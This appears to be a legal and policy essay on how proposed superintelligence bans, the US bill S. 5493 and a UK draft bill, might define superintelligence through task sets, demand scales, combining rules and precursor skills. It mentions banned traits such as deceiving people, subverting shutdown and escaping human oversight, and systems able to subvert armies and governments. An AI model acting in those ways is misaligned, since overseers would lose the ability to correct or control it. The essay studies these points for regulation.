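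It is hard to write a rule that excludes such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but can't find a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by supposing that machines simulate each other at random, more often when the translator is short, and asking which machines would turn up most in the long run, but there is no stable answer. A rule could instead require short translators to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. The rule would also have to be very strict, because even a strongly rigged machine may need only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

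A lawyer's better reply is that a statute could name a machine. That would make the measure definite, and choosing a simple, widely used programming language would probably avoid the worst distortions. But the choice would still determine how much each task counts, and a legislator would struggle to explain why those weights are right for a criminal ban.

### Google DeepMind's narrower version

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the measure to describe the path from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The report calls the measure an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, and a footnote adds that simpler tasks get more weight. Weighting is necessary because an infinite list of tasks has no unweighted average.

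They don't apply the formula literally. It gives them a continuous scale of intelligence, so they see no need to say exactly where AGI ends and ASI begins, but a criminal law needs a definite threshold.

A legislature would also have to decide whether to measure a finished model or the architecture and training method that produced it. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with the architecture and training method. But companies release finished models, and a prosecutor could test those most easily.

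Their own description of ASI covers a narrower set of tasks, requiring superhuman abilities across "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". They add that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict limit would exclude all other tasks and lose many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. A softer limit would keep every task but give more weight to the ones people are likely to care about.

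The narrower set is clearly better for a ban. The Legg-Hutter weights are tiny for most tasks that involve people. A program that describes the task of persuading a particular committee would have to describe the committee. If that made it 1,000 bits longer than the program for the coin game, the task's weight would be smaller by a factor of about 10^301. A set based on human interest can give persuasion a sensible weight and include crime and warfare, which occupational databases and wage statistics largely miss.

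Like Bostrom's "domains of interest", the phrase leaves most of the decision about which tasks count to whoever applies it, and adding future interests leaves them even more to decide. A judge in 1990 would probably not have thought of moderating a social network as a task of future human interest. Two expert witnesses today could disagree sharply about which tasks will interest people in 2040.

Genewein and colleagues also compare AI with a very high standard of human performance. As a rough guide, an ASI should reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they might build an ASI and use it to solve the problem. The AI should also be faster, perhaps ten times as fast.

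Nobody could run this comparison, because with 20,000 experts it would take 200,000 years of human labour per task. A partial substitute is the record of past attempts at problems that researchers have long failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups and had been open for more than a decade. But far fewer than tens of thousands of people had worked on it, and most tasks have no such record.

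The standard would probably also take effect too late to satisfy supporters of a ban. A system that equalled human experts at everything, but didn't surpass them, would fall between AGI and ASI on this account, so people could run millions of copies of it without breaking the law.

### Generating tasks at random

Nobody can compute the Legg-Hutter score, but an evaluator can estimate something similar. Legg and Hutter propose generating random programs that describe environments, testing the agent in those environments, and giving more weight to the ones with shorter programs. Because K can't be computed, the evaluator could instead use a measure of complexity that also counts how long a program takes to run.

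Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that turning the measure into a practical test isn't straightforward. They built a prototype that samples short programs in a very small programming language and used it to compare several simple learning agents.

An earlier test by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, the C-Test, generates letter series and calculates the complexity of each. One series of complexity 9 begins a, d, g, j, and the answer is m. One of complexity 12 alternates between two simpler series. It begins a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the answer is g. People have taken the C-Test, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that the test-taker only has to spot patterns and never act.

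An advantage of generated tasks for a regulator is that lawmakers can publish the generator while the regulator keeps the sampled tasks secret. A company can then produce as many practice tasks as it likes and estimate its own score, which helps with fair notice, but it can't memorize the answers to the secret tasks. Human volunteers can attempt the same tasks, so the regulator can also compare AI systems with people.

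The weakness is that short random programs mostly produce small, abstract games. A system could be far better than people at those games but unable to negotiate a ceasefire, or the reverse. The regulator would need separate evidence that scores on the games predict anything relevant to the law.

### Describing tasks by the demands they make

Hernández-Orallo has since worked on a different approach that starts from ordinary tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates how much of each ability a task requires. Its method, ADeLe, has 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is.

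For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble she left in a basket, after Anne moved it to a box while Sally was away. The puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities. Any task that somebody can write down gets a level on each of the 18 scales, even a task nobody has thought of yet, so this short set of scales can cover an open-ended set of tasks.

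Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on the scales. On a sample that five people also rated, GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

To measure an ability, they group the questions by their level on one scale and leave out any question that is more demanding on another scale. They then fit a curve to the system's success rate at each level. The system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A system with an ability of 2 in logic will probably fail a question at level 4 in logic, however good it is at everything else.

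An ability measured this way depends much less on the mix of tasks than the share of tasks passed does. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of one group of science questions correctly, and its ability in natural science was 4.3. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times each, its accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Measuring ability is the best answer so far to the reordering problem, because the definition no longer depends on what share of all tasks a system passes.

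The scales also predict results on new tasks. According to a later study by some of the same researchers, the predictions routinely score 0.85 or more on a standard measure of accuracy, meaning that, given one question the system got right and one it got wrong, the method assigns the first a higher chance of success at least 85% of the time. The predictions can help a regulator decide what to investigate, but they leave plenty of room for error about any single task.

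The current version covers only text and has few difficult questions about spatial reasoning or understanding other people. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what systems can do to their propensities, or what they tend to do.

Choosing scales also still means choosing which abilities to list. Zhou and colleagues have no scale for working memory or processing speed, because they don't consider these very informative about AI. "A Definition of AGI" treats each as a whole domain, and together they account for 13 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost.

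### Demand scales in a legal test

The later study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), is the closest anyone has come to using demand scales in law. It proposes a test for the European Union's AI Act, which defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. The Act therefore has much the same gap as the American bills. The European Commission's research centre published the study as external work that doesn't represent the Commission's position.

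Burden and colleagues start with 14 abilities and select four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They say that a different selection might be defensible. A model would qualify if its average level on the four was high enough, or if it reached a set level on enough of them. They leave the pass mark to the authorities, but show what different pass marks would do:

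| Model | Average level | Qualifies at 3.5? | Qualifies at 4.0? | Qualifies at 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Burden and colleagues favour a pass mark of around 4.0, and mention GPT-4o as a model that people would intuitively call general-purpose. But GPT-4o would narrowly fail with an average of 3.90, while a much smaller model trained to reason step by step would pass. The four selected abilities don't include knowledge, which Zhou and colleagues found depends mostly on a model's size. Adding the knowledge scales might well put GPT-4o ahead of the smaller model.

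These levels don't yet show how a system compares with people. Burden and colleagues suggest adjusting the scales so that one person in 10^l can solve a task at level l. One person in ten could then solve a task at level 1, and one in a thousand could solve a task at level 3. This would replace the vague wording of the proposed bans with numbers. Half of all people could solve a task at level 0.3, since 10^0.3 is about 2. A task that only one of the world's roughly 8 billion people could solve would be at level 9.9.

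A regulator could measure the lower levels with ordinary volunteers. Burden and colleagues think dozens of answers would be enough for a question that one person in ten or one in a hundred gets right. At level 5, the regulator would need about 100,000 people to expect a single success. Burden and colleagues suggest recruiting specialists for the hardest questions, or extrapolating from results on easier ones.

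Extending the curve from level 3 to level 9.9 would mean estimating a success rate millions of times lower than any in the data, and no court should convict anyone on the basis of such an estimate. Demand scales could therefore support a ban on systems that "match or exceed" most people, or even one person in a thousand, but not a ban on systems that outperform all humans.

The law would also have to say which people set the standard. A physics question that one adult in a thousand can answer might be easy for half of all physicists. The question would be at level 3 if the volunteers came from the general public and at level 0.3 if they were physicists, so the choice of volunteers would change a system's measured ability.

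A regulator could start by using such a test for screening, with new secret questions each year and human experts checking a sample of the ratings. The ratings would need more support before they could be used in a prosecution. The levels in the present version come from GPT-4o, and a defendant could fairly object to a criminal standard that depends on one company's model, particularly a competitor's.

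## Defining superintelligence without a general list of tasks

Most supporters of a ban worry more that nobody will be able to control AI than that it will beat people at physics questions or office work. In its September press release, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office said the bill aims to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". A legislature with that aim could define superintelligence by what a system could do to people and institutions, without referring to cognitive tasks.

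Weapons law already defines some objects roughly by the harm they can do. British firearms law covers any "lethal barrelled weapon", and a court need not consider what else the object can do. Under a similar definition, an AI system that could overthrow a government would be illegal even if it were bad at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry. Nobody would have to decide what "most tasks" means, and a system's ability to blackmail or hack, which occupational lists leave out or give almost no weight, could determine whether it is illegal.

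### The UK bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a detailed attempt to define superintelligence without a general list of tasks. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. He told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

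The bill has little chance of becoming law, so it is more useful as a model for other drafters. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government refused. Ministers were still considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

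Under the draft, an AI system is superintelligent if it can cause serious damage to the UK's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities in the exercise of their functions. The authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system's performance with that of humans.

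Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP introduce a bill with little more than a title and supply the full text later. After the introduction, Pinsent Masons quoted the definition almost exactly as drafted, with "capability" in place of "capabilities". Stan omits "Security" from the bill's title but quotes the same prohibition on "development, deployment and operation". The more detailed clauses come from ControlAI's draft, which Sobel could change before second reading.

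ControlAI's earlier *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This definition was narrower than the bill's in one way, because a system had to be able to do all three. Under the bill, any one of the five verbs is enough if the result seriously damages security.

Even this definition contains a short list of four authorities, which leaves out Parliament, the courts and the companies that run banks and power stations. A system that could shut down the power grid could cause serious damage, but it would qualify only if the damage came from its ability to defeat or get around one of the four. It is also unclear whether a system must be able to do this to all four or just one. One is probably enough, since British statutes normally treat a plural as including the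 singular.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can safely test whether a system could subvert the army. The result would also depend on the army's defences. An unchanged system might stop qualifying as superintelligent if the armed forces fixed the flaws in their networks, and a weaker one might qualify if they connected more weapons to the internet. Firearms law avoids this sort of dispute because a barrelled weapon now counts as lethal if it can fire a missile with more than one joule of energy, but there is no comparable unit for power over a government.

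### Four precursor skills

ControlAI's draft deals with the testing problem by regulating abilities that might show a system is getting close to superintelligence. It requires the Home Secretary to specify four "precursor skills":

- **Cybersecurity attack** is gaining unauthorised access to computer systems or networks.
- **Human manipulation** is persuading or deceiving people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm, or that are materially contrary to public safety, public health or national security.
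- **Financial resource acquisition** is obtaining enough money, credit or revenue to buy infrastructure, services or staff.
- **High-risk technology development** is designing, producing, modifying or procuring dangerous technologies, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The examples also include vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", which could be read to include an ordinary car.

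The system must be able to do these things "independently", that is, without meaningful human direction of the important steps. A model has developed a nerve agent independently if it plans everything and a chemist only follows its instructions, but not if the chemist does the planning and asks the model about one reaction.

Under the draft, a developer could go to prison for life for intentionally engaging in activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these precursor skills, though having such a skill isn't an offence in itself. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase. A developer who improves a skill unintentionally could still be guilty of recklessness. The court would presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, or helping to develop it, and then consider whether a reasonable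 person would have gone ahead.

Good intentions are no defence, because a security company that trained a model to break into its clients' networks so that the clients could repair them would also improve the model's ability to attack other networks.

The Home Secretary could add further skills with Parliament's approval, but only if greater proficiency in them is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence. Adding a skill therefore requires a theory of how a system would become able to defeat the authorities, which adding a task to a general list does not.

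### Disempowerment and the six traits in S. 5493

The American bill's definition has a similar clause alongside its cognitive one, and a system needs to meet only one of them. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September covers systems that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for instance by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the version introduced later that month as covering the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity".

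"Undermining" could mean much less than disempowering humanity. A system that flooded an election with convincing lies might undermine the US government while leaving humanity in charge. The summary mentions undermining only as a way of disempowering humanity, so a court should probably require disempowerment, but a prosecutor could argue that undermining the government is enough.

S. 5493 also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack. Roll Call also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and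 to modify the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Sanders' office gave as an example of a banned ability in a statement quoted by Gizmodo.

| Ability | ControlAI's draft | S. 5493 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Precursor skill | Precursor characteristic |
| Developing weapons | Precursor skill, if independent | Precursor characteristic, including help to people |
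| Deceiving people | Precursor skill, if harmful | Precursor characteristic |
| Acquiring money | Precursor skill | Not among the reported traits |
| Automating AI research | Separate offence | Precursor characteristic |
| Modifying itself | Partly covered by the offence of automating AI research | Precursor characteristic |
| Resisting shutdown | Not listed | Probably a precursor characteristic |

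Both lists include hacking, weapons, deception and AI research. This overlap is some evidence that the choice isn't arbitrary, though the drafters may not have worked independently. Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI has been working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

### Whether current models already have the traits

In an opinion piece for Reason in November 2026, Del Schlangen argues that S. 5493 would outlaw models that companies are already developing. He mainly cites the sponsors' September press release, which described current models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits.

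The argument about hacking is strong. Bilge (2026) reports in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that OpenAI could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger rating in the company's framework, in one of its models. The bill may require more than ordinary hacking ability, but it is hard to think of a sensible threshold that would exclude such a model.

The argument about research is less certain. Automating some experiments is different from automating "the process" of AI research and development, and a line in a press release isn't a finding about what a model can do. But the trait includes greatly accelerating research, and the article cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with most of the acceleration due to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, the pace without AI would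 have been less than 1.5 times the earlier one, so AI made progress more than a third faster. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether that counts as "greatly".

Remarks the sponsors made before the article appeared suggest two possible replies. One is that current models should be covered. According to Roll Call, Sanders said in September that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. But the bill would also temporarily pause advanced AI, after which a new federal department could approve advanced systems for release. If nearly all of those systems had a banned trait, the department could approve hardly any of them.

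The other reply is that the traits are narrower than critics think. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That fits the approval process better, but it requires thresholds that separate, for example, a model that designs medicines from one that helps design biological weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also supported the bill, but the statements Cappelletti quotes are about the danger of superintelligence in general, not the list of traits.

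The UK draft is less vulnerable to this objection because it targets improvements in a skill. A company could keep operating a model that is already good at hacking, unless the model met the full definition of superintelligence or the Home Secretary issued an emergency direction. The difficulty would come with the next model. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, cites tests in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown more than fivefold a year. At that rate, most new frontier models would presumably show a material improvement in hacking, so the draft could stop much of frontier development long before anyone built a system able to defeat the army.

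### Does this avoid choosing tasks?

Supporters of this approach can fairly argue that it avoids a general list of tasks. The UK draft defines superintelligence by an outcome, which a system could reach by hacking, bribery or a method nobody has thought of. A prosecutor's evidence is therefore not limited to a list of tasks. The precursor skills then serve as warning signs, much as a law against bombs might also restrict the sale of certain chemicals.

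The opposing answer is that the warning signs do most of the work, and they are a task set. Few prosecutors would try to prove that a system could neutralise the intelligence services if they could prove that its hacking had improved. In S. 5493, the six traits are separate grounds for a ban, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that a system was superintelligent at all. Every ability off the list has a weight of zero, and the combining rule takes the highest result:

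score = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₆)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the system displays trait i and 0 if it doesn't, and a score of 1 means the system is illegal. A program that could hack but had none of the other traits would score 1. With an equally weighted average, it would score 1/6.

If the definition used an average, a lobbyist could help a system stay legal by adding tasks that it fails, which would lower its score. Under the maximum, adding a trait can only bring more systems under the ban, but one loosely worded trait can outlaw systems nobody meant to ban. If the clause on deception were as broad as Roll Call's paraphrase, it could cover a program that bluffs at poker.

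The opposing answer is right about the precursor lists, but choosing six traits is still easier to defend than weighting 18,838 occupational tasks. A legislature can hear evidence about whether hacking helps a system escape control, but it is hard to imagine evidence that could show how much booking a school trip should count towards superintelligence.

Some legislators would go further and use a single task, AI improving itself. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Casar has called for a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. But *Reason* points out that S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

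ControlAI's draft shows how much a definition may need to specify. It divides automated AI research into six groups of activities, from generating hypotheses to manufacturing chips. It covers research only if the AI has "material autonomy", which it lacks if a person approves the plans before each important stage. The clause on precursor skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but the clause on autonomy has no equivalent wording. A company might therefore avoid the offence by having an employee approve hundreds of plans a day without reading them carefully.

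### Systems that would fall outside

Suppose an AI system were better than people at medicine, teaching, law and most other work, but poor at all the listed skills and at AI research. It would probably be legal under the UK draft, even if it took most people's jobs. Whether it met Bostrom's definition or the one in the Statement on Superintelligence would depend on how far ahead of people it was, and on how many weaknesses "virtually all" and "essentially all" allow. An adaptive computer worm that could disable police and military networks, but was useless at everything else, might be superintelligent under the UK draft.

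Supporters could reply that the first system is unlikely to exist, because the listed skills depend heavily on ordinary ones such as programming and persuasion. The draft allows for this by requiring rules on other abilities likely to produce "transferable gains" in a precursor skill. But those rules could cover general programming and reasoning, so a regulator might restrict much of what a general task set would have counted.

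The draft would also push developers towards systems that fall outside it. It requires rules on filtering out training data likely to improve the listed skills, and on making sure that training doesn't reward those skills. If the filtering worked, companies could legally build systems far better than people at nearly everything else. That would be a success if the list covered every route to losing control, but if it missed one, the Home Secretary could add the missing skill only after somebody noticed it. A drafter who still wants to ban such systems needs a general measure of ability, like the cognitive part of S. 5493.

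## Does the choice of tasks and weights decide the verdict?

If a law relied on a measure of general ability, the prosecution and the defence would each argue for the tasks and weights that suited them. Some systems would fall on the same side of the pass mark whatever the weights, but for others, whether somebody went to prison would depend on the weights chosen.

### When weights can change the verdict

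A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest group result or higher than the highest. As long as the weights add up to 1 and none is negative:

min(s₁, …, sₙ) ≤ Σ wᵢsᵢ ≤ max(s₁, …, sₙ)

If nothing restricts the weights, the average can take any value between the lowest and highest group results. Putting all the weight on the strongest group gives the highest value, and gradually shifting it to the weakest group lowers the average to the lowest. Weights can therefore change the verdict only if the pass mark lies between those two results. For example, a system whose group results range from 0.60 to 0.80 is superintelligent under every weighting if the pass mark is 0.50, and under none if it is 0.95.

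Take a system with results of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30 on three groups of tasks, and a pass mark of 0.85.

| Method | Calculation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.30) / 3 | 0.68 | Legal |
| Weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.665 + 0.200 + 0.015 | 0.88 | Superintelligent |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.30)^(1/3) | 0.61 | Legal |

The weights in the second row have to be lopsided for the system to reach 0.85. Even if all the remaining weight went to the strongest group, the weakest group could count for no more than about 15%. If the pass mark were "most", the system would pass with equal weights, and the defence would have to give the weakest group at least 60% of the total to make the system fail. A court seems much more likely to accept a weight of 15% for one of three groups than 60%. The range covers all possible weights, but the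 useful range for a court is the one that reasonable weights can produce.

A legislature could narrow the range by limiting the weights. GPT-5's scores on the ten domains in "A Definition of AGI" run from 0% for memory storage to 100% for mathematics, so unrestricted weights could give it any total. If each domain's 10% weight could be no more than halved or doubled, GPT-5's total would fall between 41% and about 76%. It would fail a 95% pass mark under any permitted weights, but whether it could do "most" of the tasks would still depend on the weights chosen.

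Choosing the task set has a similar effect to choosing the weights, since leaving a group out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Adding a group can change the verdict in ways that reweighting the old groups can't, because the system's score on the new group may fall outside the range of its other scores. A system that scores at least 0.60 on every listed group meets a "most" threshold under any weights, but adding a group on which it scores 0.10 would make it fail under some weights.

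The range also depends on what the drafter can weight. The three results in the example are averages over many tasks. If the drafter could weight single tasks instead, each result would be 1 or 0, and any system with at least one success and one failure could get any score.

### Combining rules that penalize weakness

The geometric mean in the example is lower than the arithmetic mean of the same results. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a measure of general intelligence should score systems this way. Fourati thinks a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however high its arithmetic mean, because reasoning and learning depend on memory.

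Fourati's measure uses a family of averages with one adjustable number, p:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the lowest single result. All these averages lie between the lowest and highest results, so changing p or the weights can alter the verdict only if the pass mark is in that range.

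Fourati averages the scores over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid relying on a single value. The results below use the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, although Fourati gives GPT-5's arithmetic mean as 58%, one percentage point above the total in their table.

| Combining rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
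| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

With the same test results and weights, changing the rule for combining scores lowers GPT-5's total from more than half of the points to less than a quarter.

Under the stricter rules, equal weights don't give the groups equal influence. A weak domain counts for more because the same improvement is larger in proportion to its score. In the example with three groups, one extra percentage point in any group adds a third of a point to the arithmetic mean. It adds about 0.7 points to the geometric mean if it comes in the weakest group and 0.2 if it comes in the strongest. With the harmonic mean, an extra point in the weakest group has ten times as much effect as one in the strongest.

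Fourati also calculates what would happen if a future model kept GPT-5's other scores but raised memory storage from 0% to 30%. The arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points. By the same formula, the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

That jump is partly an artefact of how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces any zero with one part in a million. With one part in a hundred, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%, and with one part in a billion it would be about 8%. The published 16% is therefore weak evidence of GPT-5's ability, and the overall 24% also depends somewhat on the substitute for zero. A statute that used a geometric mean would have to specify that substitute, and the choice could then decide a criminal case.

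The level at which the rule applies matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 70% for on-the-spot reasoning by adding up points for narrower abilities. Fourati recalculates that score with geometric means and gets 19% if the narrower abilities keep their weights, or 5% if they count equally.

As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. Similarly, GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. But these two comparisons are weak support, since a different pair of benchmarks could have favoured the arithmetic mean. The percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human-level ability are also different units.

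Even if Fourati is right about AGI, the stricter rules can only make more systems legal under a ban, because lowering p can never raise a score. They also give developers a reason to leave one weakness unfixed. If a company kept its model's memory storage score at zero and let customers store everything in files, the model's geometric mean would be zero however good it was at hacking. It is plausible that a system with real amnesia would struggle to carry out a long plan against anyone, but that defends the rule only for memory, and the formula would equally exempt a system that was hopeless only at recognizing music.

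### The same model on different tests

GPT-5 is a useful test case because researchers have scored it on both human abilities and paid work.

| Task set | GPT-5's score | Human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ten mental abilities, arithmetic mean | 57% | Well-educated adult |
| Professional work done mostly on a computer (GDPval) | 39.0% | Experienced professional |
| Freelance projects, by number | 1.7% | Paid freelancer |
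| Freelance projects, by price | 0.8% | Paid freelancer |

If "most" means more than half, GPT-5 passes only on the psychologists' list. A drafter who combined the four measures could get any total from 0.8% to 57%, depending on the weights.

The choice of tasks explains only part of the gap, because the human standard also changes from row to row. Most well-educated adults couldn't produce the legal briefs or engineering drawings that professionals produce for GDPval. If GDPval compared GPT-5 with those adults instead, GPT-5 would presumably win far more often. The units differ too, since a win rate is a share of comparisons and the 57% is a total of points for passing tests. Still, the table shows that any one of these scores is a poor guide to the others.

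*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, makes a broader comparison by applying different definitions to the same claim. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The cognitive clause in S. 5493 has a similar form, with "a broad range" in place of "many".

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by what counts as achieving it. The claim that AGI has been achieved succeeded under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on a psychometric profile, a classification of capabilities, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing workers. A sixth position rejects the yes-or-no question.

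According to the paper, the verdict depends mostly on which humans and tasks are chosen and how much access and effort each side gets, but phrases like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" obscure these choices. The arrival claim counts achievements by a permissive standard, although its mention of a well-educated adult makes it sound demanding.

One person chose the definitions, sorted them, scored them and judged the claim. Aguilera Briones says that the exercise doesn't validate the method and that other people need to apply it independently. The definitions also have different pass marks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task set. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and at least one of the negative verdicts might now be different. The paper mentions that the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of a private set of ARC puzzles, but Astra has since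 beaten the median human's efficiency on nearly all levels of a later version.

Aguilera Briones also predicts that better evidence about AI won't by itself end the disagreement, because the definitions rest on different values. That is right as long as the definitions produce different verdicts. If a system met all of them, its lawyers would gain nothing by arguing about which was correct.

### Applying the wording of S. 5493 to GPT-6 Astra

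OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is recent enough that a legal definition of superintelligence could realistically be applied to it. The test could be whether it matches or exceeds humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as in the sponsors' summary, or whether it exceeds them in most domains or tasks, as in Stan's paraphrase of the introduced bill.

Under the "most" wording, every failure counts against the prosecutor's case, but to show that Astra matches people across a broad range, a prosecutor only has to find enough varied domains where it does. Failures elsewhere don't count against that, so the prosecutor can choose the domains after seeing the results.

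The entries below are inferences from incomplete evidence, since nobody has tested Astra under either wording.

| Task set | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range? | Exceeds humans in most? |
|---|---|---|
| Human mental abilities | Probably | Unproven, because the available scale ends at the human level |
| Occupational tasks | Probably | Unknown, because nobody has run the comparisons |
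| Paid work, judged by GDPval | Probably | Unclear, because ties count as successes and Astra has no published score |
| Paid work, judged by freelance projects | Doubtful | Probably not |
| All possible tasks | No usable answer | No usable answer |
| No general task set | Probably banned for its hacking ability | Same, because the banned traits are a separate test |

The first three answers in the middle column rest partly on results from older models. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and the best GDPval scores had passed 70%. The doubt about freelance projects comes from the July results, in which the top agent completed about 16% of them. Astra came out later and may do better, but it would have to more than triple that score to complete most of the projects.

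In this comparison, the wording matters at least as much as the task set. "A broad range" probably covers Astra on three of the five general measures, but "most" doesn't clearly cover it on any. Axios reported that OpenAI's president said Astra could qualify as AGI, and a prosecutor might try to settle the matter with that remark. Under the definition in OpenAI's Charter, it comes close to admitting that Astra meets the stricter test. But the remark is tentative and isn't a measurement, and a company launching a product has reasons to describe it generously.

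Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected to the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he argued that a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also called the bill "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and warned that authoritarians could game its rules.

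Marcus makes this objection even though he supports a new AI agency and is open to a temporary pause lasting years. He also co-wrote "A Definition of AGI" with 32 others, so he isn't claiming that comparing a machine with a person is impossible. His post doesn't explain the benchmarking problem in detail, but one version of it follows from the table. A government that chose the tests could make a rival's model illegal and leave a friendly company's model alone, without changing the statute.

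The objection concerns the announced version, which says "match or exceed". If the introduced bill requires a system to exceed humans in most domains, Marcus's complaint about breadth is somewhat weaker, but the complaint about benchmarks is stronger, because "most" requires a full list of the domains being counted.

Marcus instead recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under it, developers could keep building narrow tools, and also systems well below the current frontier in "software development, cyber, and autonomous capabilities". They could build anything with greater "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing a competent independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control it.

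Aguirre's wording compares a new system with existing AI rather than with people, which avoids the problems with human standards. It still relies on a short task set, the three areas of ability it names, and "combined" implies a rule for combining them that it doesn't provide. But the wrong choice of tasks would do less harm than under S. 5493, where it could ban a safe system until Congress changed the law, because the developer would instead have to make a case to a regulator.

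### Whether AI results rise and fall together

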